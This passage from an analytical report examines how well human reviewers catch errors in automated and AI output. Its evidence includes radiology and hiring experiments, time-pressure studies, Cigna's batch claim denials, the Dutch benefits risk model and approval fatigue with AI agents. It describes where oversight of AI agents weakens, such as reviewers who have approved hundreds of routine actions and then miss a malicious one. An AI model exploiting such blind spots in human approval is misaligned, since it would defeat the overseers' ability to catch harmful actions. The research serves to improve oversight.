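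*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But radiologists also make mistakes without AI, so some of those answers might have been wrong anyway. To identify the errors the AI caused, researchers need to know how the same people read the same images without it.

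*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers had some suspicion in 23 of 30 readings of these scans with the AI's marks, and in 11 of 30 without them. The difference is 12 readings, so counting all 23 as automation bias would roughly double the real effect.

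Moderately experienced readers went from 18 unremarkable readings to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected people in both studies, but the smaller one had only nine readers, and experts in the larger mammography experiment still made errors on more than half of the bad suggestions.

Changing one's mind after seeing an AI's output isn't always a failure of review either, because the output can prompt a second look at the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology trainees gave for revising their readings. When they changed the category, the reasons were fairly evenly mixed. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust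 in the AI, and a trainee who is merely reassured by the AI is no longer reviewing the image.

### Disagreeing in the wrong places

Reviewers who often disagree with a system don't necessarily catch more of its errors. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had done in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and chose whether to get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it freely.

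People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could change it were also more confident in their predictions, but slightly less accurate. They missed the true result by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who couldn't.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so rubber-stamping doesn't explain this result. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better ones, and the adjustments they made to the worst ones were smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). An organisation that relied on these reviewers to correct serious errors would have found them less effective on those errors than on smaller ones.

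The likely reason is that participants lacked information, since they had only the same nine facts as the model and no feedback on their earlier answers. A recommendation is badly wrong when a student does far better or worse than the profile suggests, and the profile gives no sign of which students will. Participants therefore had almost no ability to distinguish large errors from other recommendations, and trying harder would not have helped them much. A teacher who knew the students might have done better. The experiment is good evidence that the freedom to intervene isn't enough, but we can infer little from it about reviewers who know something the system doesn't.

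*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report this as no evidence of automation bias, but people may still have relied too heavily on both kinds of advice.

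Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, with 904 participants, tested for what they call selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. This pattern of selective adherence did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in pursuing parents over childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful. That is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

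*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 professionals who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they would repay money, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

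The warning didn't make people follow the generic AI less than the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italian applicants.

But even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

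These findings are compatible because the professionals gave some weight to both the AI's grades and their own preferences. Part of the AI's bias therefore passed into their choices, even though they rejected many of its recommendations. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none, so the experiment doesn't suggest that the AI amplified prejudices. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the study, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The evidence for that is mixed, because the reviewers passed on some of the generic AI's bias, but there was presumably less discrimination against women than if its grades had been accepted automatically.

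In interviews, 13 of the participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override the AI. Real recruiters meet the applicants, so choosing between strangers who did sums for five minutes is a crude version of recruitment. But many workplaces, like the experiment, lack clear instructions.

### Errors are harder to find when they are rare

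The output reviewed in experiments usually contains far more errors than a working system produces, because researchers need enough errors to measure how often reviewers miss them. This probably makes reviewers look better at catching errors than they are, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants searched cluttered images for tools, a task somewhat like screening luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they say a target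 is present.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

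For a reviewer of automated output, the system's errors are the rare targets. If 500 of 1,000 outputs were wrong and the reviewer missed 12% of the errors, 60 would get through. If only 10 were wrong and the reviewer missed 30%, three would get through. Fewer errors get through in the second case, but the reviewer catches 70% of them instead of 88%, with no change in skill. This example is only an illustration, because nobody in these studies was checking a machine's work.

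Some of this caution is sensible, given the arithmetic of thresholds, but it is a problem when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. An organisation also can't expect its reviewers to match the catch rate from an experiment with many errors. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave breast radiologists a set of cases in which half the women had cancer, to study how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists. In ordinary screening, well under one woman in a hundred has cancer.

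### What a short task leaves out

A participant who uses a system for an hour can't get to know it. Experienced staff may learn over months which kinds of case it handles badly and check those more carefully, but they may also get used to agreeing with it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports the author's own experiments, in which people relied increasingly on AI that simply gave them answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. This supports the concern that staff get used to agreeing, but these were also experiments, and people in a workplace sometimes find out that they were wrong.

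Experienced staff can also get information that experiments leave out. A radiologist can compare a mammogram with last year's or ask a colleague, and a caseworker can telephone the claimant. Participants in the student prediction experiment had no such options. Doctors might also take more care with a patient than with a recorded heart sound, where a wrong answer harms nobody. Neely expects the opposite, and doubts that a credit officer or junior lawyer approving an AI's output 50 times a day would do better than physicians who knew that researchers were studying them.

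Some of these differences raise the laboratory catch rate and others lower it, so no single adjustment can correct for them all. The experiments do show that skill and freedom to disagree don't guarantee a high catch rate, even when reviewers work for only an hour and have no other tasks.

### Is a human with an AI better than either alone?

Some critics go further and argue that a human reviewer only adds noise if an AI is consistently better than people at a task. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out this position for medical diagnosis. The broadest test of it is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

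On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The first comparison is relevant to an organisation whose staff currently do the work by hand, and the second to one that already has an accurate system and is considering adding a reviewer.

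The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. A plausible explanation is that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves.

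The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved deciding something, such as whether a review is fake or which diagnosis fits. They did better, on average, on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results involved creation, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Post-editing a translation involves both, since the post-editor must decide what is wrong and then write something better.

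The critics are therefore right about many decision tasks in which the AI is already more accurate than the people checking it. But the meta-analysis compares average performance, so unless the original experiment weighted mistakes by their harm, a reviewer who adds a few small errors but stops one fatal dose would count against human review. The experiments also end in mid-2023, before the much more capable systems now in use. As systems improve, the AI should more often outperform the reviewer, and in the pooled experiments, adding a person made results worse in those cases.

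## What happens when reviewers have too little time?

Participants in most of the experiments described so far had enough time to think about each case. Reviewers at work often don't, and some have no more than a second or two.

### How the catch rate rises with time

We can model checking as a search. Suppose that in every second of checking, a reviewer has the same small chance, 1/τ, of coming across a given error. The chance of still having missed it after t seconds is then about e^(−t/τ). There are also errors that the reviewer wouldn't recognise however long the search lasted, so the catch rate levels off at a maximum, c_max:

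c(t) = c_max(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The constant τ (tau) is the time a reviewer takes to catch about 63% of the errors they would catch with unlimited time. The table below uses a c_max of 80% and a τ of 60 seconds. Both numbers are illustrative and don't come from any workplace.

| Time per output | Catch rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 seconds | 2% |
| 12 seconds (the average border check in the first section) | 15% |
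| 20 seconds | 23% |
| 1 minute | 51% |
| 2 minutes | 69% |
| 5 minutes | 79% |

Cutting a five-minute check to two minutes lowers the catch rate by about 10 percentage points, and cutting it from two minutes to 20 seconds lowers the rate by more than 45 points.

A very short check can also be worse than none. With the 5% error rate and 2% false override rate used earlier, review reduces errors only if it catches more than 38% of them, which takes this reviewer about 39 seconds per output. In practice, though, hurried reviewers may make fewer false overrides, since someone who approves everything within a second never overrides a correct output.

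In the model, the reviewer starts searching at once. A caseworker who has to open and read a file first will catch almost nothing in the opening seconds, so the real curve may stay flat for a while before it rises. The model also fits some errors better than others. A reviewer can find a wrong dose in a long list by looking for longer, but extra minutes may not help a doctor who can't tell which of two diagnoses is right.

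Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Participants could see only the part of the image under a small window that they moved with a mouse. One group had 10 seconds per image and the other had 5. The group with 5 seconds was worse at detecting weapons and, when a bag contained none, uncovered less of the image before answering. Software that gave the right verdict 85% of the time didn't compensate for the shorter time limit, and participants did worse with its help than without it.

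### Does a deadline make people follow the system?

A rushed reviewer can save time by accepting the system's answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with puzzles in which people used logical rules to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw a timer with a suggested time of 60 seconds per alien, and others saw none.

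When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people without a timer took 76 seconds per puzzle on average and followed 41% of the wrong or inferior recommendations. People with a timer took 41 seconds and followed 59%. The two groups therefore rejected 59% and 41% of these recommendations, which is close to the illustrative curve's catch rates of 57% at 76 seconds and 40% at 41 seconds. The match is a coincidence, and a person who rejects a bad recommendation may still pick another wrong medicine.

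The timer hardly affected the accuracy of people who saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, because the AI was usually right. They scored 77% without a timer and 74% with one, while people working alone scored 66% and 51%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see a three-point drop and could easily miss that staff had become much more likely to accept bad advice.

In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, the 159 participants did not follow bad recommendations significantly more often under time pressure (51% without the timer and 56% with it). They alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer, and once they had worked with it, they kept hurrying after it was removed. If reviewers at work do the same, a busy period could make their checks worse for some time afterwards.

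Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photos, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their own. They changed 17.7% of their answers after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10 seconds. Much of this extra reliance was sensible, because people who had less time made more mistakes for the system to correct.

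Seeing a wrong verdict from the system lowered participants' accuracy by 44% in the 2-second condition and 31% in the 10-second condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of time pressure.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts worked alone first and with an AI's estimates two weeks later, both times under time pressure for half of the images. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure didn't make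 these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to give the AI's estimates more weight.

The 7% understates how often experts followed bad advice, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. But some experts would probably have changed their answers without AI, since people seldom give the same estimate twice for the same image.

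Whether people answer before or after they see the system's recommendation may explain some of the disagreement between these results. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who had to answer first followed bad advice only slightly more often with a timer (44%) than without one (36%). Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to revise their first answer usually relied on the AI less. Time pressure may therefore favour whichever answer the reviewer already has, which is the system's answer when the reviewer receives a finished output to approve.

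### Decisions approved in seconds

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to internal company documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular diagnoses. Software compares claims with the list and flags mismatches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so company doctors sign the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 refusals took 10 seconds. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these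 cases. Each month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared cases.

The illustrative curve's 2% for 1.2 seconds is therefore probably too high, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't discover that a test was justified. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside reviewer who read the medical record overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The documents show how little time the doctors spent, but nobody has published the share of the 300,000 refusals that were wrong.

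Longer reviews would have removed the financial reason for the system. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary review costs. Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, the equivalent of about 30 doctors working full time for two months.

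Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in developing PxDx, rejected the explanation about speeding up payment because the company had been paying these claims before.

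Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge let part of the case go ahead, but dismissed the claims for denied benefits and allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to complain about PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff on 12 August 2026, leaving two.

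By late August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that they should represent a wider class of patients. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, under way in Connecticut, shares witnesses and documents with this one.

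A disputed report describes similarly short reviews of military targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. According to his report, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described its software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is legitimate. The 20-second figure is the officers' estimate, whereas Cigna's 1.2 seconds comes from company records.

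### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running other programs. Many agents ask the user's permission before they act. The user then has to judge a long series of small actions, usually while doing their own work.

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them properly, a problem called approval fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents encourage this. The user wants the task finished but is also supposed to interrupt it if something looks wrong. An agent also produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. To judge a single request, the user has to remember what the agent has already done and work out what it will do next, and Mitchell and colleagues say that current interfaces don't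 support this.

One paper extends Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to people who oversee AI agents, stating that "oversight degrades the overseer". It also suggests that the damage could then spread through training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so later agents may learn from careless approvals if those approvals become training data.

The claims in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper have different levels of support. The paper's account of approval fatigue fits what users report about their own behaviour. The evidence that people lose skills is more mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The training loop is possible, but the paper contains no observations of it.

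Some companies that sell agents also accept that approval fatigue is a problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) recounts an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, said that people who make repeated approvals start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Hembree points out that Amazon would benefit commercially if its customers dropped human checkpoints, because they could then run many more agents.

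According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic's data show that experienced users of its agents let them act without asking more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. Experienced users may have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring them, which could be a better use of their attention. But it could also mean that they notice problems only after the agent has acted, which is too late if it has deleted a database. Approval rates wouldn't settle this, because most requests may be harmless.

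Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used agents at work. Approving requests was a small part of what they did. They also set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it while it ran, and reviewed the results. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite field observations and a survey by Huang and colleagues, which suggest that experienced developers rarely accept an agent's first attempt unchanged and prefer to steer and edit its work as it goes.

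The developers in the interviews still took shortcuts. Some treated code as correct if it passed its automated tests, although code can pass and still not work. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, add that developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

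The interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through. All 17 developers used agents frequently and probably understood them better than most people do. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The two papers share an author, Passi, so they aren't fully independent.

### Faster production leaves more to check

Suppose a programmer writes two changes to a program each day, and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each. With an agent, the programmer produces ten changes a day, and the reviews take five hours instead of one. If the organisation doesn't provide the extra four hours, either unreviewed changes pile up or the colleague spends six minutes on each. The programmer looks five times as productive, but part of that gain depends on extra reviewing that the colleague has to do or skip.

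The increase in real organisations may be much smaller. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar in which organisations that used Cursor's agent merged 26% more changes into their programs than organisations that didn't. If the total review time stayed the same, each change would get about a fifth less time. A two-minute check would shrink to 95 seconds, and on the illustrative curve the catch rate would fall from 69% to 64%.

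Each change may also take longer to review. Someone who writes code by hand knows why each part is there and can often explain it to the reviewer. When an agent writes the code, the programmer has to work this out by reading it. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers as becoming "cognitively distant" from the code they must review, which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix. Translators who post-edit to a deadline face a similar problem, because the machine produces a draft almost instantly but doesn't reduce the time needed to check it against the original by as much.

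### Short checks, long shifts and high volume

A reviewer can have too little time for each case, work for too many hours or receive too many cases. These problems often occur together, but they cause errors in different ways and need different remedies.

Even rested, motivated reviewers miss errors when they have too little time per case, because they have to stop looking before they find them. Shorter shifts would not have helped Cigna's doctors if they still had only 1.2 seconds per claim.

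Long hours can lower the catch rate even when each case gets plenty of time. Hua and colleagues note that people get worse at matching faces the longer they keep doing it. In the model, a tired reviewer searches more slowly, so τ rises. If τ doubles from 60 to 120 seconds, the reviewer catches 51% of errors in two minutes instead of 69%. The reviewer may also stop recognising some errors altogether, which would lower c_max. More time per case wouldn't help with those errors, but breaks or a change of task might.

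Reviewers who handle many requests can become careless even without a deadline or a long shift, partly because of the prevalence effect, since nearly every request is harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of a person who has approved 300 routine actions and is ready to click again when a malicious one arrives. With only five requests, the same person would have read each one carefully. The paper concludes that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe.

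The time model gives the same result even if the reviewer never gets tired. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer has an hour. Checking every action leaves 3.6 seconds for each, so the reviewer catches about 5% of the harmful ones, or 0.5 on average. If software selects 50 suspicious actions that include 7 of the harmful ones, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each and catches about four. If the 50 were chosen at random, they would include only 0.5 harmful actions on average, and the reviewer would catch fewer than by skimming all 1,000.

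## Do better tools and information help reviewers find errors?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an error if nothing on the screen shows it. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, used a risk model to select applications for rent and childcare benefits for its staff to check by hand. The staff didn't know why an application had been selected.

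The model was one part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned a month later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks.

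### What the Dutch reviewers could and couldn't see

The state secretary for finance described the model in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Every month, before payments went out, the model gave each application a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained a mistake. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff received as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had the capacity to check. The indicators for childcare benefit included income, debts, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Until October 2018 they also included Dutch citizenship, and lacking it raised the score.

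Reviewers checked whether each application met the legal requirements. They saw the application and could ask for supporting documents, but they saw neither the model's score nor the reasons for it, so they could not review the model itself. The 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications came disproportionately from people with low incomes, no partner and no Dutch citizenship, but a reviewer who handles one file at a time can't see that pattern.

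Official inquiries did find faults in the model. The data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency that also summarises the earlier inquiries. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and had no correction for bias. The state secretary had told parliament that the agency only ever used indicators with predictive value.

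According to the agency's study, staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. This doesn't necessarily show that the model was good at finding mistakes, because under the strict rules a missing signature could cost a family its whole benefit. The state secretary also admits in the letter that staff wrongly cut benefits when applicants didn't send documents or the agency failed to record them properly. In a sample of 600 childcare files, staff sent 448 letters asking for information and got no complete reply to 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases.

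The study found no sign that reviewers treated these applicants more harshly than people the agency had selected in other ways. In the comparison group for childcare benefit, reviewers sent even fewer reminders, 14 for 197 incomplete replies. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. Similar treatment could also mean the agency was too harsh with everyone. The study deliberately didn't judge whether individual decisions were right, so it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers caught or made.

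Telling reviewers why the model had selected a file probably wouldn't have helped most applicants much. A long distance between home and childcare doesn't show that a claim is wrong, so reviewers would still have had to check the claim against the law, and the law was part of the problem. Hiding the score may even have helped, because a reviewer who sees a score of 0.95 may look for a reason to refuse. The explanations would have been more useful for exposing the model's flaws, because staff who repeatedly saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons could have objected years before the data protection authority did.

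The reviewers' decisions also went back into the model as new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If staff cut someone's benefit because the agency had lost a document, the model could learn to treat similar applicants as risky.

### When explanations help

People often cite the Dutch case as an argument for explainable AI, meaning systems that show the reasons for their output. Experiments suggest that explanations often fail to stop people from accepting wrong output. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Reviewers may assume that a system is competent simply because it gives reasons.

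Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the benefit. A reviewer can accept the output, redo the task or check the explanation, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if checking it is easier than redoing the task. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard and the explanation made a mistake easy to spot. When a maze was easy, people could check the answer about as well without an explanation. Spatola summarises a Stanford analysis that reached the same conclusion, and adds that people also need a meaningful incentive to scrutinise the output.

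Suppose software recommends refusing a benefit claim, and a full check takes ten minutes. If the explanation is "income above the limit, see line 4 of the March payslip", the reviewer can check line 4 and see within a minute that the software has counted a one-off payment as monthly pay. If the explanation is a list of 30 weighted indicators, the reviewer can't tell from it whether the refusal is right, and must either do the full check or trust the software. Both explanations may describe the software accurately, but only the first helps the reviewer find the error faster.

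Reviewers ask for this kind of information. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants had a sample solution and the points the AI had awarded. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, and asked for more information about what it could do and how it decided. These were design workshops, and they did not test whether this information would help reviewers find more errors.

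### Confidence scores and thinking first

A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It is much quicker to read than an explanation. If the score is well calibrated, outputs with a score of 90% are right nine times out of ten, and the reviewer can spend more time on the low-scoring ones. But the score doesn't show what is wrong with an output, and a wrong output can still get a high score.

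Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't. But the decisions people made with the AI's help didn't become more accurate. Reviewers can see from a low score that the system may be wrong, but if they find the same cases difficult, they have no better answer to offer. The scores are most useful to reviewers who have information the system lacks.

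Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing, such as withholding the system's advice until people had answered or asked for it, reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did. Participants least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from cognitive forcing.

Later results are mixed. Among the doctors who classified heart sounds, those who had to judge first did no better when the AI failed. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people working against a timer followed fewer bad recommendations if they answered first. A reviewer who must form an independent answer also does much of the work that the system was supposed to save, so an organisation short of reviewing time may drop the requirement. Judging first also can't supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks. The Dutch reviewers in effect judged each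 claim without seeing the model's score, and this didn't protect applicants from a strict rule or a lost document.

### Highlighting suspected errors in translations

In translation, software can show reviewers which words look wrong. Quality estimation programs predict errors without a reference translation. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether quality estimation helps professional post-editors working from English into Italian or Dutch.

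The study involved 42 professionals, but only 24 of them edited in the main comparison. Six others had corrected the texts beforehand, and 12 judged the results. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 words in the main task, which the open translation model NLLB had translated. The 24 editors worked in four groups, with three editors per language in each:

- One group saw no highlights.
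- One saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier post-editors had changed. This approximates an ideal tool.
- One saw highlights from XCOMET, a program trained on errors that people had marked.
- One saw highlights where the translation model was unsure. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off, and highlighted words whose probability varied most. This is a confidence score for each word.

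None of the highlights made editors consistently faster, and speed depended more on the editor than on the highlights. Sarti and colleagues also compared the editors' speed with highlights to their speed on a short final task without them. On medical texts, two-thirds of the editors were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to three times. This may be because checking a suspicious medical term takes longer than fixing an awkward phrase in a post. The comparison for medical texts is imprecise because the final task included only 16 medical segments, each about a sentence long.

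The highlights led Italian editors to change more of the text (12% to 16%, up from about 5% without highlights) and Dutch editors to change less (9% to 11%, down from 14%). In both languages, editors were at least twice as likely to change highlighted text as other text.

To measure thoroughness, the researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as a deleted "no", swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. The table shows how many of these the editors corrected and how many major errors of any kind remained in a sample of 148 segments. Before editing, the sample contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

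| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier post-editors | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| XCOMET | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| The translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Highlights raised the catch rate for planted errors by 16 to 19 percentage points. With 13 errors and six editors per group, each group could make up to 78 corrections. Editors with highlights made about 47 to 49, compared with 34 for editors without them. This is the study's best evidence that highlights help, because everybody can agree that a deleted "no", for example, is an error.

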